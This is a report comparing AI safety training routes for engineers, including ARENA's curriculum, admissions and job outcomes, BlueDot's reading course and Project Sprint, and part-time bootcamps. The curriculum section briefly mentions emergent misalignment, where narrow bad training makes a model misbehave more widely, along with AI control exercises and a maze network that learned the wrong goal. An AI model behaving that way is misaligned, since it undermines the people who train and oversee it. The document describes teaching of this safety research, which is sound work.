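The reinforcement learning week starts with simple simulated environments. Participants build one agent that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and another that adjusts its behaviour directly but only a little at a time. They then apply the second method to a language model, with a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Few of BlueDot's 2024 interviewees could describe this part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When Lang took the course, however, learning the reward from people's preferences was only in the bonus material.

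In the evaluations week, participants choose a danger to test for, use a language model to write multiple-choice questions about it, and run the test with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build and test agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps.

Participants spend the last week on a capstone project, and also hear careers talks and talk with alumni. One group in 2023 took a network that had learned the wrong goal in a maze and tried to find where in the network the problem arose.

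Lang was surprised to find almost nothing in the 2025 course about how to align AI systems. ARENA has since made its largest expansion of the material. McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science, with exercises on the science of misalignment, reasoning models, the psychology of language models, agents that investigate other models, and emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely. The expansion also includes exercises on AI control, interpretability tools, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

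In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to give more attention to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks people cannot easily judge. In 2026, it was still among the subjects participants most often asked ARENA to add.

### Who gets in

Applicants fill in a form, take a programming test and have an interview. ARENA looks for technical ability and for signs that a person will work on safety, since the same skills can also make AI more capable. ARENA does not consider itself an entry-level programme, and BlueDot Impact lists it among the competitive fellowships that BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course prepares people for.

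The eighth run, ARENA 8.0, took place from 25 May to 26 June 2026. ARENA received 571 applications, its most so far. About one in 21 applicants, 27 people, started the course, and 26 finished.

ARENA is meant to train research engineers, but it now takes mostly academics and people already in AI safety. Twelve of the 26 participants had a doctorate or were working towards one, in fields including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year, whereas ten of the 33 participants in autumn 2024 had done so for more than four years.

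### What participants say they learned

Before and after the course, the 26 rated their own ability in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). They also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material on their own.

| Subject (one week each) | Before | After | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
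| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| LLM evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. Ratings for particular tasks rose further. For example, confidence in building the reward-estimating agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9.

Ratings rose most for the evaluations week, but participants thought they could have learned the material alone in little more than a week. ARENA drew the same conclusion. Participants also found these exercises less polished, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a good evaluation from a poor one. The rise therefore seems to reflect how quickly people can learn the subject more than how well ARENA teaches it. The teaching probably helped most with reinforcement learning, although several participants found those lectures rushed.

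All these figures are self-ratings, and people's standards change as they learn. After the sixth run, some participants told ARENA that they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they hadn't realized how much they didn't know, so their real gain was larger than the ratings showed. When ARENA asked about this directly in 2026, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to replace self-reports with a measure of performance, but ARENA's published results still rely on surveys.

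The 9.6-week estimate also assumes that participants would otherwise have done the work. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to get through the material, and that speed mattered less. People like this would probably never have finished without ARENA.

Participants also rated the LISA building highly, at 9.4 out of 10, often because of conversations with researchers over lunch and dinner. The score was down from 9.9 in the previous run, and four people complained that crowding made it hard to concentrate.

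### Do participants find jobs?

At the end of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the teaching cannot have helped them get the jobs, though it may help them do the work. Six others were partway through applications for particular jobs, and two of those applications resulted from being at ARENA or LISA. ARENA counts these two as "counterfactual placements", but neither had been hired yet. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field.

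Earlier reports have similar limits.

| Run | Applications | Participants | Estimated time alone | Confirmed full-time safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 10.2 weeks | 4 |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 9.3 weeks | 8, mostly offered before the course |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 10.8 weeks | 4, including people continuing in their work |
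| 7.0, winter 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 9.4 weeks | None reported |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 26 | 9.6 weeks | 6, all offered before the course |

After the fifth run, ARENA said that most of the participants with job offers had come to prepare for those jobs. Across the last four runs in the table, which had 110 participants, ARENA explicitly credits the course with one part-time role and at least five applications that were still in progress. These numbers are small, but hiring can take months, so a count on the last day of a course could miss later offers.

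O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the 2023 participants after about six months to ask whether the course had helped them get hired. One participant had already joined OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities, and another had reached the final round of interviews at DeepMind. The reports on the fourth to eighth runs rely on surveys from the start and end of the course, and none includes follow-up results. When ARENA announced a ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026, it named some employers of former participants, including Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but didn't say how many people had joined each.

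### Training or a seal of approval?

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the course mainly works as a signal, because being admitted shows employers and fellowships that a person is promising. It notes that many participants have already done safety research. At least four people went on to leading fellowships after ARBOx, a two-week Oxford bootcamp that uses ARENA's material, and the author suspects they would have got in anyway. The essay also objects that ARENA's exercises have right answers, whereas researchers must decide what to test and how. It proposes replacing the exercises with four research projects of a week each.

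ARENA's programme lead, James Hindmarch, replied that good results after ARBOx could equally mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. He thought that short projects might well teach more to people who already knew the material, but that few people manage to work through it alone and many other programmes already offer research experience.

Hindmarch also mentioned an unpublished comparison of people who were close to the cutoff for admission. Attending ARENA did seem to affect what they did later, but he conceded that the signal it sends to employers could explain this. There is some evidence that employers pay attention to that signal. Soon after the 2023 run, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA which participants it was excited about.

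When ARENA asked participants in 2026 for the most valuable benefit, 18 of the 39 benefits they mentioned were skills and knowledge, and 12 were personal connections. But one former participant, commenting on the essay, said the exercises had done little to improve their research. They had gained more from the people they met, the confidence to do research, and the reassurance of being accepted. A research project could also provide those benefits, so the case for the exercises depends on whether participants later use what they practised, and nobody has measured this.

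### Courses built on the same exercises

ARENA publishes its exercises, and other groups use them for people who can't spend five weeks in London. For its summer 2025 run, ARBOx asked for some Python, linear algebra and prior study of AI safety, such as AI Safety Fundamentals, according to OAISI's page *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, spread the work over 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne between March and May 2025. Participants worked in pairs, with a different partner each week, and a teaching assistant helped remotely. The organisers calculated that the full ARENA curriculum would take 25 weeks at this pace, so they left out reinforcement learning. They charged a A$150 deposit and returned A$165 to anyone who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project.

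Nineteen of the 21 participants finished. On average, they estimated a 41.8% chance of completing the curriculum alone, which supports the idea that a timetable and a partner matter as much as the material. Three found part-time safety roles through their projects, and one accepted a place on a research programme.

TARA cost A$899 per participant, or less than £500, though it relied on volunteers and free rooms. ARENA costs far more. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* (2025) records a grant of £817,200, or about £9,700 for each of the 84 participants in the fifth, sixth and seventh runs, if it paid only for those runs.

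The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp tried teaching remotely in summer 2025, with five weeks online followed by an in-person project week in Finland. Pair programming hardly ever happened. Participants were in time zones up to 16 hours apart, worked at different speeds and had few chances to get to know each other. Most worked through the exercises alone. The organisers let about half the participants study part-time and reduced the workload for those who were struggling.

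*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that only 8% dropped out and that roughly half of the 12 participants were later working in AI safety, some part-time. The organisers had chosen people who seemed likely to contribute soon, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the course.

AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* lets each participant choose which exercises to do. The course has up to 12 places and is scheduled to meet in Montréal on 14 Saturdays from 21 November 2026 to 6 March 2027, with an instructor in the room. It requires a refundable deposit of $300. Applicants send a sample of their code instead of taking a test, and agree on a plan with the instructor before they start. They are expected to keep attending until they finish the plan.

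## Is a reading course the right start for an engineer?

ARENA and the courses built on its exercises teach through coding. BlueDot Impact advertises its Technical AI Safety course to software engineers as "the on-ramp" to the field, but the course consists of reading, writing and discussion.

The main objection is that organisations hire engineers for what they can build. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which draws on interviews with hiring managers, describes the engineer they want as someone who has shipped good code in a demanding workplace, makes sound design decisions about complex systems, and can turn vague requirements into working software. A course of readings and discussion doesn't train or test these abilities.

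BlueDot itself makes some of the strongest statements of this view. Its post *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, written for people who have just finished the Technical AI Safety course, reports that hiring managers in government, non-profits and AI companies all called an excellent project "one of the strongest hiring signals". It adds that trying the work gives people "way more information than just reading or talking to people". The post is not a neutral source, because it also promotes BlueDot's own project course.

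An independent survey of people who run AI safety organisations supports this objection (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). Several respondents said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough background to get hired, except in technical research roles. The objection is therefore stronger for an engineer who wants to do research than for one who wants to build an organisation's ordinary software.

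### What participants said in 2021

The feedback forms from the summer 2021 run support part of the criticism. A few participants found the readings very "philosophical" or abstract and wanted more examples from current machine learning. The exercises were mostly reflection questions. Participants generally skipped them or saw little use in them, partly because facilitators didn't bring them up in the discussions, though a minority found them very helpful.

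The capstone projects were better received. Participants valued having a deadline and people to report to, but many wanted more time, more help or a collaborator. The organisers suggested about ten hours of work over four weeks and published the full details only around week six. One participant wanted a 15-minute conversation about whether their idea was feasible, and another suggested that everyone discuss drafts before finishing. Most of the low ratings came from people who hadn't completed a project.

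The current technical course is less abstract than the 2021 one because it covers methods that AI companies already use, but participants still don't have to program anything.

### What an engineer can get from reading

An engineer has to decide what to build before starting, and a reading course can help with that decision. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* describes how the course changed one software engineer's work. The engineer had already read about AI safety but had never seriously looked at threat models, evaluations or the main directions in alignment research. The unit on mechanistic interpretability led them to switch to a project in that area. This is one enthusiastic account, but it shows that 30 hours of reading can change what an engineer spends months working on.

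Others describe a similar benefit. When Clifford, in *Thread*, asked people what they had gained from the alignment course, one said they could now place new facts within the field's main threats and proposed solutions, and felt more confident questioning people who knew more. Two people who replied wanted more arguments against the standard case for AI risk, and another worried that some of the approaches were out of date.

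Employers also care about this background. The hiring managers BlueDot Impact interviewed wanted applicants who could explain in their own terms why AI risk matters. Their organisations are small and can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they look for people with other motives. BlueDot concluded that lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable people, but it teaches that context and so has an interest in the conclusion. However, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* also puts BlueDot's courses first among the programmes that employers recommended for building skills, though it doesn't give the number of employers who named each one.

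A second advantage is that people can take the course while working, because it takes five hours a week, whereas ARENA is full-time. One participant in the 2021 run, who had intended to leave their job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, found that regular time to think about the field made it much easier to start planning.

Bootcamps prefer applicants who already know the field, which is why ARENA advertises mainly through AI safety channels. BlueDot says its alumni have gone on to ARENA and every other fellowship it lists, but it gives no numbers, so it's unclear how much the course improves an applicant's chances.

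These are reasons to read first, but not to stop there. BlueDot Impact quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, praising its course as one of the best "low commitment ways" to learn about the subject. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* cites his advice to study the relevant material and then start short projects.

### The Technical AI Safety Project Sprint

BlueDot Impact offers practical work in a separate course, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, in which participants complete and publish a project. BlueDot described the course as 30 hours long in July 2026 but now gives its length as 25 hours. Each week, participants meet for an hour with about eight others and an AI safety expert to discuss their progress. They must be comfortable with coding, because the expert helps them choose and refine a project but doesn't teach programming. Graduates of the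 Technical AI Safety course have priority.

This addresses the main complaints about the 2021 capstones, since participants get more than twice as many hours and regular advice. In a guide for software engineers, BlueDot Impact suggests three kinds of project:

- Fix two to five known problems in software that safety researchers use.
- Reproduce one finding from a paper and add a small change.
- Take a paper whose code is public, try to run it, and repair whatever breaks.

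The guide's example of the first kind is Anthony Duong, who spent a few weekends submitting fixes for open problems in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. BlueDot lists TransformerLens fixes among the work of past Sprint participants, but doesn't say whether Duong was one of them. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) includes projects of the second kind, such as a reproduction of a study by the research organisation FAR.AI on whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics.

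BlueDot tells participants to spend at least one full day writing up their work, which would leave about 17 of the Sprint's 25 hours for the project. One reader of the guide pointed out that choosing a paper could take up much of that time, because people have to read and understand each one before they know whether it is suitable. The weekly expert is probably most useful when participants are choosing a paper.

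Participants can apply for help with computing costs. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offers $50 to $100 for first experiments and up to $500 once these show promise. Participants spend the money first and claim it back. The wider Rapid Grants programme began on a similar scale, and early in 2026 BlueDot Impact reported 77 grants worth just over $50,000. By late November, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, it had awarded 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each. By then the grants could also cover people's time and living costs. BlueDot Impact cannot send money to some countries, including China and India.

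### The two routes compared

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* estimates that a day's work, without lunch and breaks, is about six hours. The table below therefore counts ARENA as 25 such days.

| | Technical AI Safety course | Project Sprint | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 30, over six days or six weeks | 25, with weekly check-ins | About 150, over five weeks |
| Place | Online | Online | London |
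| Cost to the participant | Free | Free, with grants for computing | Five weeks away from work; ARENA arranges housing, lunch and dinner |
| Prerequisites | A basic idea of how language models learn | Coding, and knowledge of AI safety | Good Python, and engagement with AI safety |
| Selectivity | No current figure; its predecessor accepted about three-quarters of applicants in 2022 | No figure; course graduates have priority | 27 of 571 applicants started in summer 2026 |
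| Made by the end | Short written answers | A published project | Code for the exercises and a week-long project |
| Outcome the organiser reports | 25% of graduates of BlueDot's courses in "impactful roles" within six months | Examples of jobs, funding and collaborators, but no count | 6 of 26 with full-time safety jobs at the end, all offered before the course |

The two organisations' job figures measure different outcomes, although they look almost the same (six out of 26 is 23%). ARENA counts full-time safety jobs on the last day, whereas BlueDot counts undefined "impactful roles" found within six months. ARENA also selects people who are already close to working in the field, while many of BlueDot's participants are still deciding whether to enter it. Someone who took both courses could count as a success for each.

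### What AI coding tools change

Both the objection to reading courses and the case for ARENA assume that engineers need practice in writing code, but AI tools now write much of it. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells participants to let AI write all the code for a Sprint project, arguing that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research. It recommends spending the time on choosing experiments, interpreting surprising results and writing, because these develop participants' judgement and are what other people will notice.

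BlueDot recommends that participants check whether model-written code runs the intended experiment by asking the same model for a summary and questioning it until they feel confident. This check is weak because a model that got the experiment wrong may also describe the code wrongly. People who have built a transformer by hand are better able to spot such mistakes.

BlueDot's advice also conflicts with one of its own arguments for projects, that they teach some of the skills needed in technical interviews. An engineer who leaves all the coding to AI will get little practice in those skills. The Sprint's small grants don't normally pay for subscriptions to coding tools such as Cursor either.

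Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. People usually decided what to do, and Claude usually decided how. The more a person knew about the subject of the work, the more Claude did per instruction. This gives engineers some reason to learn about AI safety as well as programming. However, the study covered coding in general and didn't test whether a short reading course provides enough expertise to make a difference.

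Opinions differ on whether ARENA's exercises are still worth doing by hand. The former participant who said the exercises had done little for their research argued, in a comment on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, that coding agents can now handle most of the details. The commenter thinks the hard parts of research are asking good questions and designing experiments, and that people pick up the underlying knowledge along the way. The essay proposes a preparatory week on practical skills such as coding with AI, setting up infrastructure and estimating how much computing power a project needs. It also suggests a week of contributing to public software, partly because people who rely on AI may not develop a sense of what good code looks like.

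Participants in ARENA's summer 2026 run often asked for the course to add ways of working with coding agents, which ARENA lists among the most common requests. But when they named their favourite part of the course, 22 of the 26 chose neural network fundamentals, interpretability or reinforcement learning, where people build and study networks themselves. One said that the day spent building GPT-2 felt like months of learning in a few hours. Enjoying an exercise doesn't prove that it helps later, but this one takes only a day, so an engineer can write a transformer by hand once and still use AI for the project.

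Employers seem to care more about what applicants build than whether they wrote it all themselves. In the 2025 survey Barnes described, employers encouraged applicants to build things with AI and show them publicly.

### An engineer with a full-time job

Suppose a software engineer writes good Python but has never trained a neural network and can't easily take time off. BlueDot's two-hour introduction, AI Foundations, covers the background that the reading course requires. The estimates below assume ARENA's six-hour day when an organiser doesn't state the hours.

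| Order | Approximate hours | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, reading course, then ARENA | 180 | Five weeks off work, and few applicants get in |
| ARENA's exercises alone | 290 or more | Keeping going without a timetable or partner |
| A part-time version on 14 Saturdays | 85, plus any work at home | Finding a group nearby |
| A project at once | 20 to 40 | Choosing something useful |
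| Introduction, reading course, then Sprint | 57 | Little systematic practice in machine learning |

The first option means a long wait. For the summer 2026 run, ARENA closed applications on 8 March, ran its coding test until 5 April and announced its decisions on 15 April. Successful applicants had less than six weeks to arrange leave before the course began on 25 May. This engineer would also start behind most of the other participants, who already knew some machine learning.

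Studying alone avoids the selection process but takes far longer. ARENA's participants thought they would have needed 9.6 weeks, or about 290 hours, to learn the material alone. At five hours a week, that is more than a year, and a beginner would probably take longer. One participant doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it. A shorter plan is to do only the most useful parts. A former participant who commented on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* thought these were the work on transformers and a few of the interpretability exercises, and that they would fit into a week, or about 30 hours.

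Starting with a project makes sense for an engineer who already knows which problem to work on. BlueDot Impact recommends that people without much machine learning background reproduce tests of models, because many of these tests need little specialist knowledge. Fixing software tools also relies mainly on skills the engineer already has. But the Sprint favours graduates of the reading course, so an engineer who skips the course may have to work without a mentor.

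For an engineer who hasn't chosen a problem, the reading course followed by the Sprint looks like the best start. The two take about two-fifths as long as ARENA, fit around a job and end with a project to show an employer. The engineer can then apply to ARENA if they find during the project that they need to learn more machine learning.

An engineer with a strong portfolio may not need to start with a course. Hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact recommended that such people apply for jobs first, because applicants often underestimate their experience and can reapply later without penalty. People who need time away from work to make the change can seek funding. According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, 84 people or projects have received Career Transition Grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000.
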